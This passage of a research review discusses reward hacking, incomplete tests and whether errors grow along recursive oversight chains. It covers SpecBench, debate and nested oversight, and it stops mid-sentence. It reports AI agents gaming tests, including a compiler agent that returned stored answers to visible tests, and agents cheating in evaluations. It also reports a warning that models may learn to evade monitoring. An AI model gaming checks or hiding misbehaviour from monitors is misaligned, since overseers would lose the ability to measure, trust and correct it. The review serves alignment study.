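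But the share of reward going to such programs did not grow during training, although the effort-shifting assumption predicts that it would. It was already at its usual level in the first steps, and the untrained models made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. One reason may be that each wrong program was specific to its task. The most common type of error appeared in 55 programs, no two the same, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Correct programs also got as much reward as wrong ones that passed in the same group.

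The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. A larger model might find patterns that these couldn't, especially in a longer run. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that training will widen every gap in a check. That risk is greatest when the same flaw earns a reward across many tasks.

### Larger programs and longer tasks

More capable agents work on much bigger jobs, where a check is likely to cover a smaller part of what matters. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 such jobs, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked. A second set, which they never saw, combined the features that the first set tested separately:

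gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. The gap never exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on some over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

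Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, which is a little misleading because deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but not in combination, a mistake it could make without intending to game the tests. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information that combined queries need.

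One deliberate exploit shows how selection on a check works. An agent building a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, first produced a genuine one that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that returned stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the second program because it had the higher visible score. No training took place, but a training method that rewarded only visible tests would also have favored the second program.

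Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, which is encouraging, but developers also give stronger models longer tasks, which tends to widen the gaps.

Agents also cheat on long tasks outside SpecBench. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents cheated in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January are that long, so the figure may depend heavily on a few tasks.

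Cheating can also make it very hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that it could complete with 50% success. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Training a model on scores that count cheating as success would reward the cheating.

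These results describe how trained models behave, but they can't show that incomplete checks in training caused that behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides some evidence that training matters. It reports that every model examined on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute infers that the details of training substantially shape this behaviour. Its counts are minimums because the AI monitor probably missed some cheating.

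### A stricter check during training

The most direct remedy is to catch more bugs before training rewards them. In the example with two obvious bugs and 18 subtle ones, raising recall on subtle bugs from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the number missed from 12.8 to 7.4. It would also lower the average reward for a subtle bug from 0.7 to 0.4, so fixing one would increase the reward by twice as much.

A more sensitive check raises more false alarms, but these seem to do less harm in training than misses do. Gupta and Joshi describe a code generation experiment that compared checks with the same J of 0.3. The model's final score was 16.0 when the check erred mostly by rejecting correct programs, 14.6 when it erred mostly by accepting incorrect ones, and 20.8 with a perfect check. The difference between the two imperfect checks is small, but it supports OpenAI's choice of an oversensitive checker for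 training.

A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't reliably predict how much a better check will help. In one study in the survey, a far more accurate checker of maths answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another study retrained AI judges on inputs that had fooled them. Wrong acceptances during later training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and all eight collapses caused by such errors disappeared. A new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

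Developers can also look for gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends stress-testing a check with many unusual outputs to find the wrong ones it accepts. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This count predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong code (rank correlation 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. But this only works if a stricter test already exists.

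### Fresh feedback from an expert

Over-optimization begins when further training raises the check's score but lowers real quality. In the Atari example, the reward model was frozen, so nobody could correct its mistakes once the agent began to exploit them. Leike and colleagues proposed collecting human feedback throughout training, so that people could see such behaviour and train the reward model to score it lower.

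Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a version that needs less of an expert's time. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment research. A weaker AI graded most of the work, and a stronger AI stood in for the human expert. In one method, they stopped training when the expert's scores began to fall, then collected new written feedback to improve the weaker grader's instructions. In the other, they retrained the grader on the expert's feedback at regular intervals.

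They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100 percent is the gain from having the expert grade everything.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader only, stopped near its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions updated from expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
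| Grader retrained on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Most of the gain came from retraining the grader. For research plans, updating the instructions was no better than using the original grader and stopping. Timing still matters because stopping in time prevents further damage, and Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse. Written feedback was also important, since a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps after every update.

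The experiments covered two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. A bigger limitation for bug-finding is that they treated the expert's verdict as correct by definition. Ye and Benton were studying work that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge in full. If a human expert reviews a sample of the model's code and overlooks the same subtle bugs as the assistant, the expert's scores won't fall and nobody will know to stop training. The retrained grader will also miss those bugs, because fresh feedback helps only with flaws that the expert can find.

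Even a perfect expert may need to step in often. Gupta and Joshi report that in the artificial arithmetic tests, a correct check on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. If each correct verdict takes hours of expert review, checking half of the steps would be impractical.

### Checks kept out of training

A held-out check is one that developers use to measure a model but never to reward it. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the model is probably learning something about the training check instead of the task. Held-out tasks exposed the inflated score in Zhang's experiment, and SpecBench's hidden tests exposed the false compiler.

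Developers who find a gap this way will want to add the hidden tests to training. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by showing agents tests that combined several features, while still scoring the agents on the original hidden tests. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. More tests helped when an agent could do the work but had no signal that it was necessary, and could widen the gap when the work was too hard.

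A held-out check also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the best held-out score, they have selected for that score, even though they never used it as a reward. The effect is probably small with only a few choices, but it grows if they adjust the training after every result. They would then need a new check to find out how good the chosen model is.

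A held-out check can also miss the same bugs as the training check. If neither can detect a certain kind of security hole, both scores will rise while that kind of hole becomes more common. The held-out check should therefore use a different method or different information, such as tests in realistic use or a long review by specialists.

METR raised a related concern after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch more serious problems. METR warns that if later models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection, and that outside testers can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

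## Whether errors grow or shrink from one level of checking to the next

A model trained on an incomplete check may later help people check its successor. If it overlooks the bugs that the first check missed, the next model can learn to write them too, and may then help check a third. Leike and colleagues called it an open question whether errors grow or shrink along such a chain, and their case for recursive reward modeling depends on the answer.

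### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues reason about agents in the way that mathematical induction proves a statement about every whole number, by showing that it holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. People can judge the first agent's work unaided, so they can train it to do what they want. If help from a trustworthy agent is always enough to train a trustworthy successor, the second agent is trustworthy, and so is every later one, including agents whose work nobody could judge alone. The argument requires that reward modeling produce agents that act as the user intends, and that the build-up of errors stay within some bound.

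Induction requires that if agent k's error is at most ε, then agent k + 1's error is also at most ε, with the same ε in both places. This is a much stronger condition than the assistant usually helping. Suppose people working alone would miss 60 percent of the flaws in the second agent's work and 80 percent in the third's, which is harder to judge. With an assistant, they miss 20 percent and 35 percent. The assistant helps a great deal both times, yet the share of missed flaws still rises. Experiments that compare assisted with unaided people, like most of those on summaries and code, don't test whether the condition holds.

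Leike and colleagues also expect the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation as the number of levels grows, and to leave the details to systems that have earned trust. They compare this to a company in which each manager, including the chief executive, evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. If every employee is very competent, such a company can do work that no single person could evaluate.

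The comparison is a little too favorable, because a company's employees have different backgrounds and make different mistakes, whereas Leike and colleagues allow all the agents in the chain to share parameters or even be copies of a single model.

### A simple model of the error at each level

Let e(k) be the share of agent k's work that contains an error nobody catches. A simple model of the chain is

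e(k+1) = a × e(k) + b

Here b is the new error that would appear at each level even with a perfect assistant, and a is how strongly the assistant's errors carry over to the next agent. In the table, b and the first agent's error are both 0.05. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

| a | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 9% | 9% | Settles at 10% |
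| 0.9 | 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 17% | Settles at 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Rises by 5 points per level |
| 1.5 | 5% | 12.5% | 24% | 41% | 66% for agent 5, and still rising |

If a is below 1, each level reduces the errors passed to it, and the total settles at b / (1 − a). If a is 1 or more, the total keeps rising until the formula no longer applies.

The error rate can stay bounded, as the induction argument requires, and still be high. With a = 0.9, for example, half of the work eventually contains an uncaught error. When a is below 1, reducing b lowers the eventual error rate in proportion. When a is 1.5, halving b only delays reaching the same error rate by about two levels.

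Keeping b constant is also optimistic, because the tasks get harder at higher levels. If b rose by one percentage point per level, the total would keep growing, eventually by two points per level, even with a = 0.5. In his 2023 talk, Leike guessed that people already evaluate high-level tasks worse than low-level ones. His example was economic policy, where he doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which policies are good.

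In a 2024 talk, Leike argued that an assistant makes a system easier to evaluate, and that the assistant's own job is in turn easier to evaluate. This gives a reason to hope that b stays small.

### What decides how strongly errors carry over

The factor a combines two things: how many errors in the next agent's work result from each error in the assistant's, and how many of those some other check catches. If each assistant error leads to s errors, and other checks catch a share c of them, then

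a = s × (1 − c)

An assistant that never notices a certain kind of bug can approve it in thousands of training tasks, so s may be well above 1. If s is 3, the other checks have to catch more than two thirds of the inherited errors for the total to level off.

The value of c depends heavily on whether the checks miss the same bugs. Suppose a second checker catches 70 percent of ordinary bugs. With s = 3, a would be 0.9, and errors would settle. But if it catches only 50 percent of the bugs that the assistant missed, a is 1.5, and errors grow without limit. People and AI reviewers tend to miss some of the same bugs, so recall on ordinary bugs is the wrong figure to use for c.

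Leike and colleagues suggested that developers could make a chain self-correcting by combining the judgements of several agents (an ensemble) or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

Ensembles help only with errors that the members don't share. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reported that the majority vote of 15 workers running Claude Sonnet had an error rate of 14.5 percent, compared with an average of 14.7 percent for the individual workers. For 15 workers running Claude Haiku, a weaker model, the figures were 54.5 and 56.5 percent. An ensemble like this would lower a only slightly.

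The case for agents that look for mistakes is better. In the Codenames experiment, a critic prevented nearly all the extra harm from rewarding a model for fooling its overseer. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for such repairs to work in a chain of language models, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. If each stage has an error rate ε, the chance of at least one error in L stages is

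1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ

A repair stage, which restores correct output, can keep the error bounded however long the chain gets, but only if its own error rate is lower than the error that has built up since the last repair. For example, with 2 percent error per stage, 18 percent of outputs are wrong after ten stages. A repair stage that is wrong 5 percent of the time would cut that to 5 percent, but using it after every stage would raise the error from 2 percent to 5 percent each time.

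Experiments show that extra rounds of criticism can introduce errors. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of AI review raised the average number of real errors found per piece of work from 2.64 to 3.03, and the number of false findings from 5.23 to 8.47. The paper's explanation is that the reviewer had already found the easy errors and, under pressure to report something new, made some up. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model criticised another's reasoning for up to four rounds. Accuracy fell between rounds at least once in nine of 11 setups, partly because the critic sometimes objected to correct steps.

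Most of those setups still finished with higher accuracy than they had after one round, and some of the dips were small, such as from 94.4 to 93.9 percent. The rounds also all took place at a single level, so they are better evidence about b than about a.

People can also stop errors from spreading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review process in which several AI agents work in sequence, and warns that an early mistake can spread to every later stage. To prevent this, it proposes keeping people at the main decision points. For instance, if an AI writes the description of a pull request, the developer corrects it before any AI reviewer reads it. This would help with a failure seen in CRBugBench, where AI reviewers relied on a description that didn't match the code, but human correction works only for mistakes that the developer can recognise.

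### Amplification and summaries of summaries

Worries about errors in a chain date back to the proposals for building one. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and others had proposed. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines amplification, written Amp(M), as a person answering a question with access to a model, M. In the simplest version, developers train M to imitate Amp(M), so that the model learns to do alone what the person could previously do only with its help. The person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

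With unlimited data, model size and training time, a model trained to imitate a person's assisted answers would behave like an enormous tree of people who can all consult one another. In recursive reward modeling, the model learns from the person's assisted judgements instead, and under the same conditions the tree would contain trained models as well as people. Hubinger calls it a very open question whether such a tree would be aligned, because it is hard to work out what the models in it would do.

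Both limits assume perfect training at every stage, so neither settles whether errors accumulate. With imperfect training, amplification can multiply errors quickly. Suppose a person consults the model ten times to answer one question, and a single wrong reply makes the answer wrong. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, the person's answer is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If the next model learns to imitate those answers and the person consults it ten times, the error rate rises to 63 percent.

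Christiano treated reliability as a separate problem from capability, to be solved by combining several unreliable copies into a more reliable system. In the example, the person could ask three copies each time and take the majority answer. If the copies make mistakes independently, at least two are wrong together about 0.03 percent of the time. The person's answer is then wrong about 0.3 percent of the time, so the error shrinks from one level to the next. But if all three copies share half of their errors, the person's answer is wrong about 5 percent of the time, and the error grows.

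A 2021 OpenAI project on summarising books shows another way that errors build up. Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A person could judge each step without reading the book. But if the model leaves an event out of a passage summary, the event is unlikely to reappear higher up. If each level keeps 80 percent of the important events, about 51 percent remain after three levels. A person who compares the final summary with the summaries just below it won't notice the omission, because the event is missing from both.

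### Many small steps or one large one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. The stronger model then becomes the trusted overseer of one that is stronger still. They call this nested scalable oversight. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step:

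P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

This makes a short chain look better, but with fewer steps each overseer faces a much stronger model. Engels and colleagues capture the trade-off with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseen model's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer succeeds with probability

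p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

At equal ratings that is 50 percent. An overseer that is 400 points behind succeeds one time in 11.

How far behind the overseer is depends on the task as well as on general capability. Let G be the total gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the task, meaning its lead in rating over a model of equal general capability. If ratings in the task rise point for point with general capability, dividing the gap into n equal steps gives

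d = G/n − A

and the chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table applies these formulas to a gap of 800 points.

| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 23% | 85% |

When the overseer has an advantage, a few small steps do much better than one large one. Past a certain number of steps, the smaller gaps no longer make up for the extra chances to fail. When the overseer has no advantage, extra steps only make things worse, and Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best. In this model, nested oversight therefore depends on checking being easier than the task of the system being checked, which is a form of Leike and colleagues' assumption that evaluation is easier than generation.

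To see how real models might fare, Engels and colleagues estimated ratings from four games that stand in for oversight. They then calculated the best achievable success rate when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability.

| Game | Estimated chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Wargames, a simulated crisis at an AI company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code, detecting a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
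| Mafia, a party game with secret roles | 13.5% |
| Debate, judging which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |

Debate's figure is barely above chance, although it is much higher than the others. The judge chooses between two sides, so guessing is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

Of the four settings, Backdoor Code is the closest to finding bugs. As models became more capable, they improved faster in the opposing role than as overseers, so the overseer's advantage shrinks with each step up the chain. Two steps of oversight worked best for a middle range of capability gaps, and one step worked best for larger gaps.

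These estimates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary bugs, which nobody is trying to hide, because the overseer faces an opponent in all four games. On the other hand, the programs in Backdoor Code were far simpler than a real codebase and had no faults spread over several files. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. For these reasons, the shape of the trade-off is more useful than the percentages.

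### When one step affects the next

Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and multiplied the results. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors compound or fade. This dependence could matter more than any individual success rate.

A chain in which every step must succeed is more likely to succeed if its steps share causes of failure. If ten steps each succeed 95 percent of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds 60 percent of the time. If a single blind spot causes every failure, the steps tend to fail together, and the chain could succeed 95 percent of the time. By contrast, shared blind spots do harm when several checkers read the same code, because any one of them could have caught a bug the others missed. But in the 5 percent of cases where a chain with a shared blind spot fails, no level is likely to notice.

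Dependence between steps does more harm when steps can partly succeed. Multiplying the success rates assumes that each overseer is fully trustworthy once it has passed, so a model with a few uncaught flaws counts as a complete success. Those flaws may make it a slightly worse overseer. If the success rate drops by one percentage point per step, from 95 percent at the first to 86 percent at the tenth, the chain succeeds 37 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if the rate stays at 95.

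The formula also leaves out repair. Under it, a failure at the third step ruins the chain even if the fourth overseer would have discovered it. If later checks caught and fixed half of the failures, each step would in effect succeed 97.5 percent of the time, and ten steps would succeed 78 percent of the time. Multiplying success rates can't show whether errors shrink between levels, because the calculation assumes they never do. To find out, researchers would have to run several connected steps and measure how an error at one level changes the error at the next.

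### Judging a critique of a critique

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests several connected levels, though without training a new model at each one. It proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

At the lowest level, an AI answers a multiple-choice question twice. At the next level, a judge reads both answers, explains which parts are right and gives their own answer. A judge one level higher reads two such critiques and the original answers, then also answers the question. The researchers gave people questions from a Chinese school maths exam and a test for university English students, on which the AI did better than they did. The AI was a small or large version of the language model Qwen2.5. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

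| Test and model | AI's answers | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, small model | 46.09% | 43.75% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Maths, large model | 63.28% | 43.75% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, small model | 52.34% | 34.38% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, large model | 65.62% | 34.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

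On the maths questions with the small model, the AI's answers were right 46.09 percent of the time. People who judged those answers were right 53.12 percent of the time, and people who judged the AI's critiques were right 56.25 percent of the time. This is encouraging because the people were worse than the AI at the original task, but their judgments were right more often than its answers.

The table is weak evidence that errors shrink from level to level. In three of its four rows, accuracy fell at the highest level. Every human score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each test had 64 questions. If so, the rise from 53.12 to 56.25 percent is a difference of two questions, and changes between neighbouring levels don't mean much.

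Higher levels also involve more work, which could improve accuracy by itself. Wen and colleagues checked this in a separate experiment in which people wrote all the answers and critiques. They compared judging critiques with a majority vote among lower-level judgements that took about the same total effort. On five tests, judging critiques was zero to four percentage points more accurate than the vote. Adding another level on two of the tests raised accuracy again, by three and six points. Recursion may therefore improve accuracy slightly more than the extra effort alone would, at least when people do all the work.

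A more serious problem is that, in the experiment with AI answers, Wen and colleagues removed every question that the AI always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for comparing levels, but it excludes the AI's most consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, both answers and both critiques are likely to contain the same mistake, so a judge has no disagreement to notice.

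Their experiments with AI judges show how much this matters. They took hard questions that the model sometimes got right and recorded how often an AI critic reached the correct answer after reading different pairs of answers.

| Answers the critic read | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One correct, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

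When both answers were wrong, Qwen almost never recovered. At the two higher levels, each model recovered from two wrong answers less than 5 percent of the time.

Based on these rates, one level of criticism would reduce the error only slightly at best. Suppose 70 percent of Qwen's answers are wrong. If the mistakes in its two answers are independent, the critic often sees one right answer and one wrong one, and the error falls to about 67 percent. If the two answers are always right or wrong together, the error stays at about 70 percent.

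Both models are old and small, and current ones would probably be much better at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. But a better critic doesn't necessarily recover more often when both answers are wrong, and it would have to do that to stop a shared error from reaching the next level of checking.

### Not knowing which level a task is on

All of these models assume that people know how many layers of help a task needs. Leike didn't know how to tell, and in 2023 he described what could go wrong if an AI can tell but its supervisors can't. While being trained on level 3 tasks, the AI might recognise that one is really a level 4 task, where nobody can reliably evaluate its work, and do anything on it.

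He suggested evaluating the assistant's own work some of the time, with further assistance where necessary. His 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, describes the full version. People judge each piece of assistance separately, then use it to judge the task one level up, so every verdict ultimately rests on human judgement.

Doing this every time would take a great deal of work. If each evaluation uses ten pieces of assistance and the chain has three layers of assistants, a complete check takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 judgements. If people check each piece with a probability of 5 percent, the average drops to fewer than two. But if one piece in 1,000 has a serious flaw, people would then check a flawed piece only once in every 20,000 pieces on average.

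Random checks also don't solve the problem of the unknown level. Leike's example of a complicated test case shows why. If a person thinks they can judge the test unaided but misses a bug in it, every judgement above it relies on their wrong verdict, and more checks of the same kind would only confirm that verdict.

Keeping the chain short is one way to limit the damage. Even with a = 1.5, the second agent in the simple model has an error of only 12.5 percent. Leike argued in 2022 that recursive reward modeling won't scale indefinitely, but that it only has to scale far enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research, which could then produce better methods. In the 2023 talk, he agreed with a listener that level 2 alone would get people very far.

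### Leike's assessment in 2026 and the objection to it

By January 2026, Leike had more evidence about how hard the first few levels are. His team's research at Anthropic in 2025 had made little progress on fuzzy tasks, his term for hard tasks without clear-cut answers. Their best guess at the reason, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved*, was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model or a judge reason had nothing to improve. If that is right, the disappointing results reflect the available test tasks more than the methods, and researchers lack good tasks for measuring whether errors grow or shrink.

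Finding bugs is often less fuzzy than the tasks Leike had in mind, because a failing test can settle whether a bug is real. Deciding whether a design is sound, or whether a codebase has been checked thoroughly enough, is much closer to those tasks.

Jacob Pfau objected to Leike's post, arguing that the average quality of a model's judgement is the wrong thing to worry about. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. Pfau added that fuzzy judgements can't be set aside for special checking because they occur throughout the work. A model that writes a codebase makes dozens of them, such as how to structure the code and which results look interesting enough to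 report. He also expects such errors to become more common as models move beyond work that people understand well.

Pfau and his coauthors developed the argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They describe a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers decide whether the next is safe, and those judged safe then help assess their own successors. Even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, they argue, the assessments could contain serious undetected errors. As with code, training on human approval mainly removes the mistakes that reviewers notice.

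Bowkis and colleagues also argue that individually sound pieces of evidence can add up to a false conclusion. For example, if each of five independent checks has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 2 percent chance that the checks share an assumption that hides the flaw, the risk is about 2,000 times as high. They doubt that recursive reward modeling or debate, in their existing forms, can handle this, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

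Their argument is stronger for safety research than for software. They point out that science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose the mistake, as when physicists abandoned the aether, the invisible medium they thought carried light. But a mistaken safety assessment might lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone could correct it. Most software can fail without causing a catastrophe, and its users can then complain. Their feedback doesn't come from another AI, so it can catch errors that a whole chain of assistants shares. However, it arrives late and reveals little about bugs that cause no visible failure.

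Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, despite the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks. Simple changes to training had worked well in 2025, and automated audits, in which one AI tests another for bad behaviour, rated each new generation of Claude models as more aligned than the last. He also thinks researchers can avoid most of the chain by building one system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than aligning a superintelligence themselves. They could still read and understand the system's work, because alignment is their own field and the system would be at roughly human level.

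Leike proposes to compensate for weak judgement in such a system with quantity and measurement. Several areas of alignment research already have numerical measures of progress. A model with poor taste in research questions could try many of them, and people could pick the best findings and have models replicate those many times. Repetition by the same model removes random mistakes but not shared ones, so this only partly answers Pfau. Still, a replication involves running an experiment, so its result doesn't depend on the model's opinion unless every copy makes the same mistake in setting it up.

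## Methods meant to make checking complete

Better reviewers, extra reviewers and estimates of unseen bugs do not show that no bugs remain. Researchers have proposed three ways to get closer to showing that none remain: an assistant that looks only for gaps in the evaluation plan, a debate between two competing models, and a mathematical proof that a computer checks.

### Looking for what the plan leaves out

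An evaluation plan lists the aspects of a piece of work that people and assistants will check. Because the plan has to cover everything that matters, Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that one agent write it and another look only for what it omits. Suppose a plan for a bank's software covers wrong balances, weak passwords and malformed input. The second agent points out that nobody will check what happens when two people withdraw money from the same account at once. A person can see that this matters and adds it to the plan.

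This search is much smaller than a search for bugs, because a plan might fit on one page. A single good suggestion can also expose a whole class of bugs. But an agent's failure to suggest anything proves as little as a clean bug report. A third agent could look for what the second one missed, but then someone would have to check the third agent's list, and so on without end.

Adding agents helps at first, but as with code reviewers, adding more doesn't help with an aspect that none of them would think of.

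Leike and colleagues mention that feedback from a plan's real-world results would also end the regress. If customers overdraw their accounts by making two withdrawals at once, the bank learns that its plan had a gap, whether or not any agent could have predicted it, but only after the damage is done. Even with a complete plan, the assistants can miss bugs in the aspects it lists.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a similar regress. An answer may have a flaw that a person can't see, the claim that it has a flaw may itself be flawed, and so on. They proposed a game between two models, with a person as the judge:

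1. Both models see a question and give their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The person decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model gains exactly what the other loses.

In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the person judging the debate only has to assess the claim about passports. Each debater picks the best reply to the last statement, so they never list every argument for every destination.

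Alice and Bob can narrow a disagreement about a long computation to exactly one step. Suppose Alice states the result of a million steps and the value halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then gives the value in the middle of that half, and Bob picks again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the person can check.

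*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a pull request. One model writes the code, and a second model reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person then only has to look up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

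Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With real models, whether debate works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

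A reviewer that is rewarded for finding flaws has a better reason to keep looking than one that developers have asked to stay quiet about minor problems, but it can still miss flaws.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

The halving game works only if Bob knows which half contains the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that a very large number has no factors. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number does have factors, but the test doesn't find them, and for some large numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. So Bob can't tell which range to dispute.

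Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is faulty. If Bob has to guess, each debate ends at a randomly chosen step. Checking ten different steps this way gives a 1 percent chance of finding the fault, and an even chance would require checking 500. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were faulty, ten checks would find at least one about 65 percent of the time. A few random checks are therefore good at exposing an argument with many faults, but they will probably miss a single bug, which can be enough to ruin a program.

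The person can't solve this by rejecting every long argument whose steps look fine, because a correct argument looks the same. The problem has also come up in practice, in earlier experiments with human debaters.

One remedy is to require the first model to write out its whole case in a form people can judge. For a pull request, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. That gives up the main advantage of debate, that the debaters need to spell out only the part they disagree about.

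### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that claim, and Bob gives new probabilities. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more when the error is larger.

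The same 1,000-step argument can be split into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob believes that exactly one block contains a fault, but he doesn't know which. He can consistently say that the whole argument is false and that each block is 90 percent likely to be sound, because the ten 10 percent chances add up to one certain fault. If Alice picks a sound block, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. She splits that block into ten smaller ones, and he rates each of them 99 percent likely to be sound. By the time they reach single steps, his estimate is 99.9 percent, and the person will almost certainly find that the chosen step is correct. Alice gains very little from these rounds, and she has already lost points because Bob rejected her original claim.

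The paper's main theorem has two parts:

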